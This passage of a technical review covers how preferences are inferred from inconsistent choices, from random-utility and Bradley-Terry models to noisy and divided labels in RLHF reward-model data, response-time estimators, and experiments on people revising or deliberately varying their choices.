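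Finally, the class of permitted preferences must be closed, meaning that if a sequence of permitted preferences approaches a limit, the limit is also permitted. Without this restriction, the analyst could fit every finite record perfectly with preferences that come closer and closer to total indifference, and so never learn anything about options outside the record. For classes that are not too flexible, such as expected utility preferences, Chambers and colleagues also show how fast the estimate improves. If the true preference agrees with only slightly more choices than a rival, the number of choices needed to tell them apart grows with the inverse square of the difference, so half the difference requires about four times as many choices.

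Their theorem recovers an order of preference. *Recovering utility* (2023) gives conditions under which an estimated utility function also converges when choices are noisy.

The method still requires people to choose correctly more often than not, which is a substantial requirement that a person who usually gives in to temptation doesn't meet. If a person's tastes really change, they have no single true ranking for the method to find, and the result only describes what they choose most often.

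### Noise in utility or in attitudes to risk

Two models with the same utility function can still yield different values from the same choices, depending on where the randomness enters. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015; journal version 2018) shows this for attitudes to risk.

They consider a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 10% and $1 otherwise. The utility of an amount m is

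m¹⁻ᵂ / (1 − w),

where a higher w means more aversion to risk. (If w is 1, the utility is the logarithm of m.) People with w below about 0.19 prefer the gamble, and everyone else prefers the $5.

In the standard model, the person calculates the expected utility of each option, and random noise then affects the result. In a *random parameter model*, the noise affects w instead, so the person is more cautious on some occasions than others but always picks the better option given their current w. The table shows how often someone would take the gamble under each model, using the logit formula with β = 1 for the first and noise of a similar shape for the second.

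| Typical w | Noise in utility | Noise in w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.32 | 33% | 47% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 36% |
| 2 | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 44% | 1% |

When the noise is in utility, the probability of gambling falls as w increases to about 0.75, then rises again. This absurdly implies that extremely cautious people gamble more often than moderately cautious ones. The formula makes all differences in utility very small when w is large, so noise of a fixed size has more influence and choices become nearly random. Someone who takes the gamble 33% of the time could have a w of either 0.32 or 2, and no value of w fits someone who takes it only 10% of the time.

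Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem extends beyond the logit formula. It occurs whenever independent, identically distributed noise is added to this type of utility, for any pair of gambles in which one is riskier than the other. Larger prizes make the problem worse. As the payoffs in the example grow, the turning point falls towards 0.19, so the model can't yield a higher w than that for anyone who usually picks the safe option.

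They then fitted both models to choices by 253 people in an experiment Andersen and colleagues published in 2008. The last two columns convert the estimates into the certain amount that would be as good as an even chance of $10 or $100.

| Group | w, noise in utility | w, noise in w | Certain amount, noise in utility | Certain amount, noise in w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.66 | 0.75 | $39 | $37 |
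| Most risk-averse subjects | 1.46 | 1.87 | $24 | $19 |

The difference is modest for the whole group but larger for the most cautious people, as the theory predicts. Nobody knows the subjects' true attitudes to risk, so the estimates alone can't show which model is right. The main reason to prefer a random parameter model is that the standard one contradicts the meaning of its own parameter. But if one option is better for every value of w, the random parameter model gives the other a probability of zero, so a single mistaken choice of $4 over $5 would contradict it. An analyst would have to allow for such mistakes separately.

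In the same comparison for patience, the estimated discount rates were almost identical, at 0.27 with noise in utility and 0.26 with noise in the rate itself. The same problem can arise in principle, but only for payments much further in the future than those in typical experiments.

### Ranking, strength of preference and what to do

A different behaviour model can change the inferred ranking, the strength of the preferences or the action a learner recommends, and any of these can change without the others. Under both models, the estimates for the most cautious subjects imply that they prefer more money to less and dislike risk. But an assistant choosing between $21 for certain and the even chance of $10 or $100 would take the gamble under one model and the $21 under the other.

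The ranking also changes in the holiday example. The table shows what each model implies if an assistant has to book the same holiday every time.

| Model | Ranking | Strength of preference | Holiday to book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error | A, B, C | unknown | A |
| One preference, different error rates | A, B, C | unknown | A |
| Bradley-Terry | B, A, C | B over A by 0.44, A over C by 0.89 | B |
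| Random utility | usually A, B, C or B, C, A | unknown | depends on the aim |

Under random utility, booking A gives the person their favourite most often, but it also gives them their least favourite 40% to 45% of the time, compared with at most 5% for B. B also ranks higher on average, beating 1.4 of the other two options while A beats 1.1. The choices don't show how much the person enjoys A on the days they want it, so we can't tell from them which of these aims matters more.

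Sometimes a disagreement about the ranking has no practical effect. If the holidays by the sea are sold out, every model in the table recommends B over C. The strength of the preference could still matter if B costs more. The Bradley-Terry model implies that the gap between B and C is 1.33, three times the gap between B and A. But if comparisons with A are harder, the gap between B and A could actually be the larger one. The person may pick the better hotel 95% of the time because the difference is easy to see, even if it matters little to them. The sea might still make them much happier than the mountains.

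The recommended action can differ even when the ranking is the same. Discarding the inconsistent choices gives the ranking A, B, C, which is also the most common ranking under random utility, with a weight of 50% to 55%. If the person's tastes really change, the assistant should ask before each trip, because the person will then get what they want every time. If they always prefer the sea but find the comparison difficult, they would book the worse holiday 45% of the time when asked to choose between A and B.

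## Filtering or modelling disagreement in language-model preference data

The 300 holiday choices all came from one person. Developers who train language models usually have a huge number of comparisons from many people, each of whom answers only a small fraction of the questions.

A rater sees a prompt and two answers, and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these picks to fit a reward model that scores answers, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a data set of people's ratings of answers from many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model named Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer.

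Developers often build the reward model by replacing the last layer of a trained language model with one that outputs a single number, r. They then fit the Bradley-Terry model by minimising the average of this loss over all comparisons:

−ln σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. The size of the gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability that the model gave to the opposite pick, so a surprising label has more influence than an expected one.

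If each prompt has only one pair of answers, compared by only one rater, the data can't contain a cycle, so the Houtman-Maks rule would keep every label. Two labels then conflict only if the analyst assumes that people should judge similar pairs in similar ways. The reward model builds in such an assumption because it computes all its scores with the same parameters.

### Flagging labels as errors

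In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many labels might be wrong in five public data sets.

| Data set | Source of the labels | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | a language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
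| HH-RLHF | people | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | people | 355,456 | 47.77% |

HH-RLHF is a collection of comparisons that the AI company Anthropic gathered to make its models helpful and harmless. To find suspect labels, Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, an open-source library based on a method by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2021). The method needs a classifier, trained on other samples, to predict each sample's label from its text. Roughly, it flags a sample labelled "bad" if the classifier's confidence that the sample is good is at least as high as its average confidence for samples labelled "good".

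A flag therefore shows that the rater and the classifier disagree, but the classifier may be wrong. A classifier that had learned nothing would contradict about half of the labels even if every label were correct, and the figure for SHP is close to that. Pan and colleagues name the library but not the classifier, so it is hard to judge how much of the 38.97% comes from weak predictions.

The data format may also matter. Pan and colleagues study reward models that score one answer at a time, so the 321,600 samples are probably single answers rather than comparisons. A rater who correctly picked the less bad of two bad answers would then have labelled a bad answer "good", and the classifier could reasonably label it "bad".

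Even a perfect classifier would flag honest disagreement, because it would predict the majority's preference for every rater, and the minority's labels contradict that prediction.

### Limiting the influence of outliers

Instead of deleting labels in advance, an analyst can treat corrupted labels as *sparse outliers* and identify them while fitting the rewards. Comparison i gets its own correction δᵢ, which the analyst adds to the gap gᵢ between the scores of the preferred answer and the other one. The analyst then chooses the scores and corrections that minimise

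Σ [−ln σ(gᵢ + δᵢ) + λ|δᵢ|].

A positive correction raises a label's probability under the model but adds a penalty of λ per unit, so most corrections stay at exactly zero. Setting the derivative to zero shows that a correction is worthwhile only if the label's uncorrected probability is below 1 − λ. The correction then grows until the probability reaches 1 − λ, which limits the size of any label's gradient on the scores to λ. At λ = 0.6, a label with an uncorrected probability of 1% contributes a gradient of size 0.6 instead of 0.99, so outliers still affect the scores, but less than they would without the correction.

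Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, leaves outliers out altogether. It tries to match each labelled sample with a prediction by the reward model, either for the same text or for another. The cost of matching sample i with prediction j is

Cᵢⱼ = (distance between the two texts)² + (loss of prediction j against label i),

where the distance measures how much the texts differ in meaning. An optimisation program looks for the cheapest way to match a fixed share, κ, of the data. A label that conflicts with the predictions for all similar texts is expensive to match, so the program tends to leave it out. The reward model then learns from the matched samples, and the process repeats with the new predictions.

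Unlike the Houtman-Maks rule, which discards the fewest observations needed to make the rest consistent, SelectiveRM discards a share fixed in advance. Pan and colleagues set κ, the share it keeps, to 1 minus the share that Cleanlab flags. This setting would exclude about 39% of the samples in HH-RLHF.

They tested the method on the three data sets with the fewest flags. They converted the ratings to "good" and "bad", flipped 20% of the training labels, and measured the mean squared error on unflipped test labels. The third column shows the best of 15 other methods for handling wrong labels.

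| Data set | Ordinary training | Best other method | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

They also used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. With SelectiveRM, its share of safe responses to adversarial requests rose from 72.7% to 74.5%, as judged by another language model.

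SelectiveRM clearly helps when labels are wrong, as many were in this experiment because the researchers had flipped them. The results don't show that the labels it would drop from ordinary data are errors. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on correct labels agreeing more with the labels of similar texts than wrong labels do. A label that records a minority opinion breaks this assumption, because it correctly reports what the rater thinks but conflicts with other people's labels.

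### One reward for a divided population

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that a single Bradley-Terry reward fitted to varied preferences ranks answers by their Borda count, as it did for the balanced pairs in the holiday example. An answer's Borda count reflects how often it would beat a randomly chosen alternative when a randomly chosen rater compares the two. It largely ignores how much each rater gains or loses.

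*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose that, compared with not having an option, having it raises utility by 1 unit for 70% of people and lowers it by 10 for the other 30%. The average change is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so the option does harm overall. Now suppose 1,000 people each make one noisy choice under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1.

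| Group | Pick the option | Reject it |
|---|---|---|
| 700 people who gain 1 | 512 | 188 |
| 300 people who lose 10 | 0 | 300 |
| Everyone | 512 | 488 |

The option wins 51% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives it a score of about +0.05 and ranks it above the alternative. The outcome would be the same even if the 300 people lost 1,000 units each, because they already reject the option almost every time.

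Deleting the minority labels makes the problem worse, because the remaining labels all favour the option and its fitted score rises without limit. Of the 488 deleted labels, 300 were correct reports from the people with the most at stake.

Even deleting only true errors would not help. If a filter removed just the 188 labels from people who gain from the option but rejected it by mistake, the option would win by 512 to 300 and its score would rise to 0.53, even further from −2.3. Those mistakes were the only evidence that the majority cared little about the option. Limiting the influence of outliers, with λ = 0.6 as above, would change nothing, because the model gives every label here a probability of nearly one half.

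Aouad and colleagues show that this problem is general. They assume that a person's utility is linear in an answer's features and that the differences in features between the two answers follow a normal distribution. The fitted reward then points in the direction of a weighted average of everyone's utilities. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) across comparisons, where p is their probability of picking the first answer. People with the clearest preferences therefore count least, since the weight for a single comparison is 0.25 if the person is undecided and about 0.01 if they pick the same answer 99% of the time.

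One of their examples has two groups of equal size, which we can imagine judging answers by accuracy and friendliness. The first group values a unit of accuracy at 2 and a unit of friendliness at −1. The second values accuracy at 0 and friendliness at 1. The average values are therefore 1 for accuracy and 0 for friendliness. But the first group's choices are more decisive, so the reward model gives the second group about 46% more weight. As a result, a unit of friendliness is worth 23% as much as a unit of accuracy in the reward model.

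More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the reward model approaches the wrong ranking as the data grow. Nor can a cleverer method always recover average utility from pooled choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) proved that for any method there are populations in which the best option has a much higher average utility than the one the method selects. The guaranteed worst-case ratio between the two is at least

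(β/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵝ) / (1 − e⁻ᵝ),

which is about 5 when β is 10. The bound grows with β because people who choose very reliably reveal almost nothing about how strongly they feel.

### Keeping several utilities

A *mixture model* gives each group of raters its own utility function. To fit one, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) alternate between assigning each rater to the group whose rewards best explain that rater's labels and fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model to each group. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a *distributional* reward model, which instead predicts a distribution of possible scores for each answer. A wide distribution is a sign that people may disagree about the answer.

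Neither approach can recover information that the labels don't contain. As the first section showed, an analyst can't tell from pooled choices whether the population is divided or each person's answers vary, but can tell from repeated choices if it's known who made each one. In this example, if everyone chooses twice, about 28% of people in the divided population give two different answers, compared with 50% if all 1,000 people are alike. If there are exactly two groups and the sample is large enough, three independent answers from each person are sufficient to estimate the size of each group and how often its members pick the option.

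Repeated labels are much less informative about how strongly people feel. Someone who would lose 10 units from an option picks it about once in 22,000 comparisons, and someone who would lose 5 picks it about once in 150, so the two look the same when each person gives only a few labels.

The developer also has to decide how to combine the groups' utilities. Chakraborty and colleagues aim to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. This rule would reject the option whether the 30% lose 5 or 10, but it would also reject an option that 99% of people loved and 1% slightly disliked.

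### Following the majority

Aouad and colleagues propose the *sign estimator*, which doesn't require a record of who gave each label. It selects the utility function that contradicts the fewest labels. This is the Houtman-Maks rule applied to a restricted set of utility functions, and it resembles the method Chambers, Echenique and Lambert used to recover one person's preference from choices with errors. But an analyst using the sign estimator doesn't have to regard the contradicted labels as mistakes, because the aim is to find what is best for people on average.

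For this to work, individual utilities must be spread symmetrically around the average. Then, if two answers are equally good on average, for everyone who prefers the first by some amount, someone else prefers the second by the same amount, and each answer wins half the time. If we raise the average utility of the first answer, it wins more than half the time. So the majority always favours the answer with the higher average utility.

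In the accuracy example, the two groups deviate from the average by equal and opposite amounts, so the sign estimator gives friendliness an average value of zero. But in the case of the 70% and the 30%, the deviations are not symmetric, with one group's utility 3.3 above the average and the other's 7.7 below it. Because 51% of the labels favour the harmful option, the sign estimator ranks it higher, the same mistake the ordinary reward model makes.

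The method also needs a lot of data. Aouad and colleagues prove that its error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as many. Finding the utility function that contradicts the fewest labels is NP-hard in general, so they approximate the count of contradicted labels with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training. The usual smooth substitute, the logistic loss, would turn the method into an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

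The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, based on real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to another in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers then fitted a utility function to each simulated person and treated the average utility as the truth. The ordinary reward model disagreed with this average about 11.6% of the time, and the sign estimator disagreed 8.2% of the time. When the researchers increased the variance of people's utilities twelvefold, these rates rose to 18.2% and 11.2%.

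The sign estimator also did better than Chakraborty and colleagues' mixture model, even though the mixture model used information about which labels came from the same person. With two groups, the mixture model did better than the ordinary reward model, but with three or five it did worse than with two, perhaps because each group then had too few labels. Each simulated user in the data set labelled only five pairs.

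These results are encouraging because the researchers did not make the simulated people's utilities symmetric. But preferences simulated by a language model may vary less, or more regularly, than real people's opinions do. The mixture model would probably also do better with more labels from each person.

### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times to find out which option a person prefers. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to recover the average utility of many anonymous raters, even if each makes only one choice.

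One approach assumes that people decide according to the *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists often use for choices between two options. The rater accumulates evidence in a random walk that tends to drift towards the better option. The speed of the drift, v, is the difference in utility, and the rater answers when the evidence reaches a threshold, b, on either side. If we ignore the response times, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with probability σ(2bv). Response times also let us tell a strong preference from a weak one, because the evidence reaches the threshold sooner when the drift is faster.

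At b = 0.5, the people who gain 1 from the option take 0.23 units of time on average, and those who lose 10 take 0.05. The estimator gives each choice a weight that depends on its response time, here about 8 for an answer after 0.05 units and about 0.4 for one after 0.23. It adds the weights of the choices for the option, subtracts the weights of those against, and divides by the number of choices. With enough data, the result approaches the true average of −2.3. Echenique and colleagues prove that this works for any distribution of utilities within fixed limits, symmetric or not, and that the analyst can estimate b from the response times.

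The crucial assumption is that everyone has the same threshold, because Bradley-Terry choices can't distinguish strong preferences from careful choosing. Suppose the 30% would lose only 1 unit each but choose ten times as reliably as the others. The labels would be the same as before, yet average utility would be +0.4, and the option would be worth having. In the drift-diffusion model, the careful people would have a threshold of 5 and take about 5 units of time, 100 times as long as people who lose 10 units. Response times therefore contain the missing information, but an estimator that assumes a shared threshold can still estimate utilities wrongly. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for thresholds that differ.

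Their real data come from an experiment by Amasino and colleagues (2019), in which 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The researchers estimated each person's preferences separately, averaged them, and tested how closely each method could recover the average from anonymous choices. Only the relative importance of money and delay was comparable, so they measured similarity in direction. It was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 without, equivalent to errors of about 4 and 6.5 degrees, so both methods came close.

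Nobody has yet shown that inferring preference strength from response times works for language models. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard data sets don't record response times, although recording them would take little effort. A rater comparing two long answers also spends much of the time reading, so a fast reader could look like someone with strong opinions. The model can be extended to include time spent on things other than deciding, but researchers would have to estimate that time for texts of very different lengths.

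### Labels that may not express a preference

All these methods assume that a label expresses a preference, perhaps with some error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should test this before deciding how to combine the labels. They distinguish four kinds of response:

| Response | What produces it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | the rater has no preference but has to answer | exclude it or give it less weight |
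| Constructed preference | the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever seems important | improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | the process fails, for instance because the rater misunderstands the task | repair the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | the rater has a real attitude, though it may not be fully settled | train on it and represent disagreement |

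They accept that a random utility model can describe constructed preferences well. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, it makes sense to treat this as a weak preference for A. But the model would describe someone who has no opinion, or who reacts to the order of the answers, in the same way.

Their evidence comes from people who rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two very similar items. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of these cases (20%). In PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the scores differed by this much in 240 of 673 cases (36%), although these prompts were less similar and some pairs had real differences in meaning. In the pairs the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100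 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases from PRISM in which the prompt and the answer were identical. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to measurement artefacts and one to a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The 44 cases can't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for having scores at least 15 points apart.

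The classification also depends heavily on what the rater was judging. The researchers classify changing scores for a greeting as non-attitudes because a greeting gives people little reason to prefer anything, and changing scores for a controversial answer as constructed preferences because several views of it are reasonable. This is plausible, but the repeated scores show only that the answers changed, not whether the person had no opinion, changed their mind or used the scale differently the second time.

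In PluriHarms, removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency goes together with more permissive judgements and so is not symmetric noise. Part of this pattern could come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering by consistency could then favour strict raters over lenient ones without making the labels more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether such filtering would improve reward models.

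They also consider the reply that better noise models would be enough. A Bradley-Terry model could have extra parameters for each rater and each type of question, which would solve some of the problem. If people answer at random about greetings, for example, the model can learn a β near zero for greetings and give those labels almost no weight, much as if they had been excluded. It could also learn that some raters are more lenient than others. But if every rater sees the same wording, no extra parameter can show that a different wording would have reversed their answers. To find that out, the developer would have to ask the question in another way.

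Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who pass attention checks still make inconsistent choices, so more attentive raters wouldn't fully solve the problem. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the variation in consistency, so developers can't easily pick consistent raters in advance. Developers could still repeat a few questions and see who gives the same answers.

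But a consistent rater may be answering a different question from the one the developer intended. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they may disagree about an answer even though each gives the same label every time the question is repeated. The developer would discover the misunderstanding only by asking them what they thought "helpful" meant.

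## Whether inconsistent choices are mistakes, by the evidence of repeated questions

A repeated question can show that someone's answer has changed, but not whether either answer was a mistake. In some experiments, researchers therefore show people their contradictory answers and let them revise. In others, they tell people in advance that a question will be repeated, so that nobody contradicts themselves without noticing.

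### Showing people their contradictions

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, count a choice that violates a rule as a mistake if the person would not stand by it after understanding the rule and what they had chosen. They began by offering 110 people, mostly students, several rules for choosing between lotteries. For example, if a subject adopted transitivity and that rule came up for payment, the computer picked A over C for them once they had picked A over B and B over C. Otherwise they made the last choice themselves. Adopting a rule therefore meant giving up control over choices between lotteries they had not yet seen, but about 85% of subjects adopted each of the six main rules.

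The subjects then chose between lotteries that had produced many violations in earlier studies. People who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as people who had not. Finally, the subjects saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their choices, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
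|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way whenever the same pair comes up | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| The choice from a menu of three also wins in a pair | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| A lottery with better chances at every prize level wins | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Mixing both lotteries with the same third one changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

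The overall figure of 47% combines very different results for different rules. When people had picked A once and B once from the same pair, they usually changed a choice, and nobody dropped the rule. They treated cycles similarly. Most of the conflicts people left unresolved involved rules about mixtures of prizes and chances, which may be harder to understand. Tiredness may also have contributed. In a version with more conflicts to review, people left 33% of the first ones unresolved and 65% of the last.

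Some people may have changed their choices only to obey a rule. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that says anyone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose C over A. Only about 10% of subjects adopted any given opposite rule. When their choices conflicted with an opposite rule they had adopted, they dropped the rule 35% of the time and changed their choices to fit it 20% of the time. Obedience could therefore explain part of the 47%, but probably not most of it.

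An online version with 500 people is less convincing. It tested only the rule about mixing lotteries, known as independence, and its opposite. People changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well. Those who scored above average on a test of careful reasoning were about as likely to drop independence (30%) as to change their choices (27%). If violations of independence were slips that reflection corrects, careful reasoners should have favoured the rule more clearly.

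### Revised choices a few weeks later

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, measured how often people change an answer merely because someone asks about it. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. They presented the same choice in several forms, such as a two-stage gamble and a single gamble with the same final odds. If a student's answers differed, the researchers showed the student both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. The students also reviewed pairs of answers that already agreed.

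Of these students, 237 came back for a second session two to four weeks later. Across both sessions, they made their answers agree in 46% of the inconsistent pairs but changed only 1.9% of the consistent ones, so the question alone was not enough to make people change their minds. Between the start of the first session and the end of the second, inconsistencies between different forms of a choice fell from 22.4% of the possible number to 8.4%, and cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

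The fall in cycles is less impressive than it looks. To resolve a cycle, students typed in a ranking and the program changed their choices to match, so even a random ranking would have removed the cycle. The average number of cycles per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session but had risen back to 0.8 by the start of the second.

One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students' choices late in an investment plan depended on whether they had turned down a safe option earlier. This happened in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end.

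When students revised their choices, 46% of their explanations were that they had made a mistake the first time, and 38% were that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for consistency. But the second explanation describes a new preference, so the original choice may have been right when the student made it.

The revisions had little effect on the inferred attitude to risk. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a model in which each person has a stable attitude to risk that noise disturbs at every choice. The variance of the noise fell by about 70% over the two sessions, while average risk aversion showed no systematic change. We would expect this if the original contradictions were mostly noise. However, the model assumes that everyone follows expected utility theory, so it treats every departure from the theory as noise.

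Simply repeating a choice has a weaker effect. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Breig and Feldman (2021) in which people could revise some of their earlier decisions but nobody pointed out any contradictions. Their consistency, measured by a version of the Afriat index on which 1 is perfect, rose only from 0.68 to 0.76. Benjamin and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gaudeul and Crosetto in which people could keep changing their choice for 20 seconds. Adding a clearly inferior decoy influenced their initial choices but not their final ones. Some violations of regularity may therefore be first reactions that people correct if they have time.

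### Switching on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva asked 80 students to choose between the same lotteries several times. At first the repetitions were far apart and came without warning, and 90% of the students switched at least once. When the same question came three times in a row, with advance notice, 71% still switched, though they can't have forgotten their previous answer.

The students switched almost only when neither lottery was clearly better. In one such question, they chose between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a lottery paying 32, 45 or 56 tokens. When this question came three times in a row, 45% of them changed their answer at least once. In a separate test with ten times the stakes, 13 of 26 did so. People also switched on other kinds of questions. In another group, 34% switched between payments at different dates, and in a third, 42% switched between ways of dividing money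 among three people.

On one of the spaced repetitions, the students could pay one token, worth five cents, to let a simulated coin toss decide, and 29% of them did so at least once. Changing tastes do not easily explain this, because a person who follows expected utility theory would take whichever lottery they preferred at that moment and keep the token.

Theories of deliberate randomising explain why someone might pay for a coin toss. In the theory Agranov and Ortoleva use, a person is unsure how cautious to be and judges each option by the least favourable of several attitudes to risk. Suppose lottery A is as good as a certain $10 under one attitude and $4 under another, and lottery B is the reverse. The person values each lottery at $4. If utility is linear between $4 and $10 under both attitudes, a coin toss between A and B is worth $7 under either, so the person prefers it to both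 lotteries.

Switching has a similar effect, because the experimenters pay for one answer selected at random. Someone who answers A twice and B once has a two-thirds chance of getting A and a one-third chance of getting B. That is worth $8 under one attitude and $6 under the other, and they value it at the lower figure. The single choice of B is neither an error nor a sign of a passing preference for B. If an assistant discarded it and always provided A, the person would get something they value at $4 instead of $6.

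In a questionnaire afterwards, none of the students said they had switched by mistake, though people may not always know or admit their reasons. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 109 students in Rome. The table shows how often a student gave different answers to the same pair of lotteries.

| Pairs | Repetitions spaced apart | Repetitions in a row |
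|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.3% | 20.4% |
| Hard | 38.4% | 27.1% |

Manghi and colleagues attribute the decline to inattention, which disappears when the repetition is obvious, and consider the remaining switching deliberate. The decline may exaggerate the role of inattention. Each pair appeared four times in the spaced phase but three times in the phase with repetitions in a row, so students had fewer chances to switch in the latter. That phase also always came second, when students had already seen every pair several times.

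Unlike Agranov and Ortoleva, they found a lot of switching on easy pairs, perhaps because not all of their easy pairs were obvious. In one, a 37.5% chance of 10 and a 12.5% chance of 30 had the same expected value. Manghi and colleagues found that switching depended on the chances of winning nothing or the top prize, and suggest that people's attention moves between these features.

Deliberate switching is hard to reconcile with the revision experiments. Most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects wanted to choose the same way every time and corrected themselves when they had not, but most of Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects varied their answers to a question they knew was the same. The way the experimenters asked could explain part of the difference. Showing subjects two of their answers next to a rule those answers break suggests to them that something is wrong, while asking them the same question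 three times in a row may suggest that varied answers are welcome.

### Hard comparisons and different people

Agranov and Ortoleva's results do not fit the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people switch most often between options of nearly equal value. In one question, students chose between a certain 17 tokens and a lottery that paid 17 or 18 with equal probability. The expected values differed by half a token, or 2.5 cents, yet only 6% of the students ever switched when the repetitions were spaced apart. In the hard questions, expected values differed by up to 7.25 tokens, and 39% to 51% switched. Estimates of each student's attitude to risk did not explain the pattern either.

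People seem to choose reliably when they can easily see which option is better, even if it is only slightly better. A learner that assumed a fixed β would infer a larger utility gap from the half-token difference than from the hard questions.

In pooled data, differences between people can look like hard comparisons. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example from an experiment on snacks. KitKat beat M&M's in 84% of choices, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks in 58%, and KitKat beat Fruit Snacks in 61%. If everyone had the same utilities and only the size of the gap mattered, KitKat should have beaten Fruit Snacks at least 84% of the time. We might conclude that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. But the following population, in which nobody ever hesitates or errs, produces the same percentages:

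| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

As with other pooled data, asking each person twice would separate the two explanations.

Some pooled percentages do point to hard comparisons. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time, no mixture of people whose choices depend only on utility gaps can explain the data. Si developed a statistical test for such patterns and applied it to the snack data and to judgements of how similar images are. In both cases, differences between people explained the data well without any hard comparisons. Pooled choices are therefore weak evidence of difficulty, though some comparisons may still be hard, since Agranov and Ortoleva saw the same people switch.

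Noise can also make two ways of asking about a preference appear to contradict each other. People often choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one, and psychologists have cited this as evidence that stable preferences do not exist. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that choosing and pricing need not be equally noisy. Suppose everyone prefers the safer bet and chooses it 90% of the time, but gives it the higher price only 60% of the time because pricing is difficult. The percentages differ by 30 points although nobody's preference has changed.

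O'Donoghue and colleagues found that people favoured the safer bet more in choices than in prices in about 70% to 80% of the experiments they examined. Once they allowed for noise and differences between people, 80% to 90% of the experiments were compatible with stable preferences. But when they used data linking each person's choices to that person's prices, and assumed that tastes and noise follow normal distributions, they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The deviations went in both directions about equally often. A rejection could also mean that the assumptions about noise are wrong.

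### Weak preferences and noisy ones

Choices alone can't distinguish a weak preference with little noise from a strong preference with a lot of noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show how response times can help.

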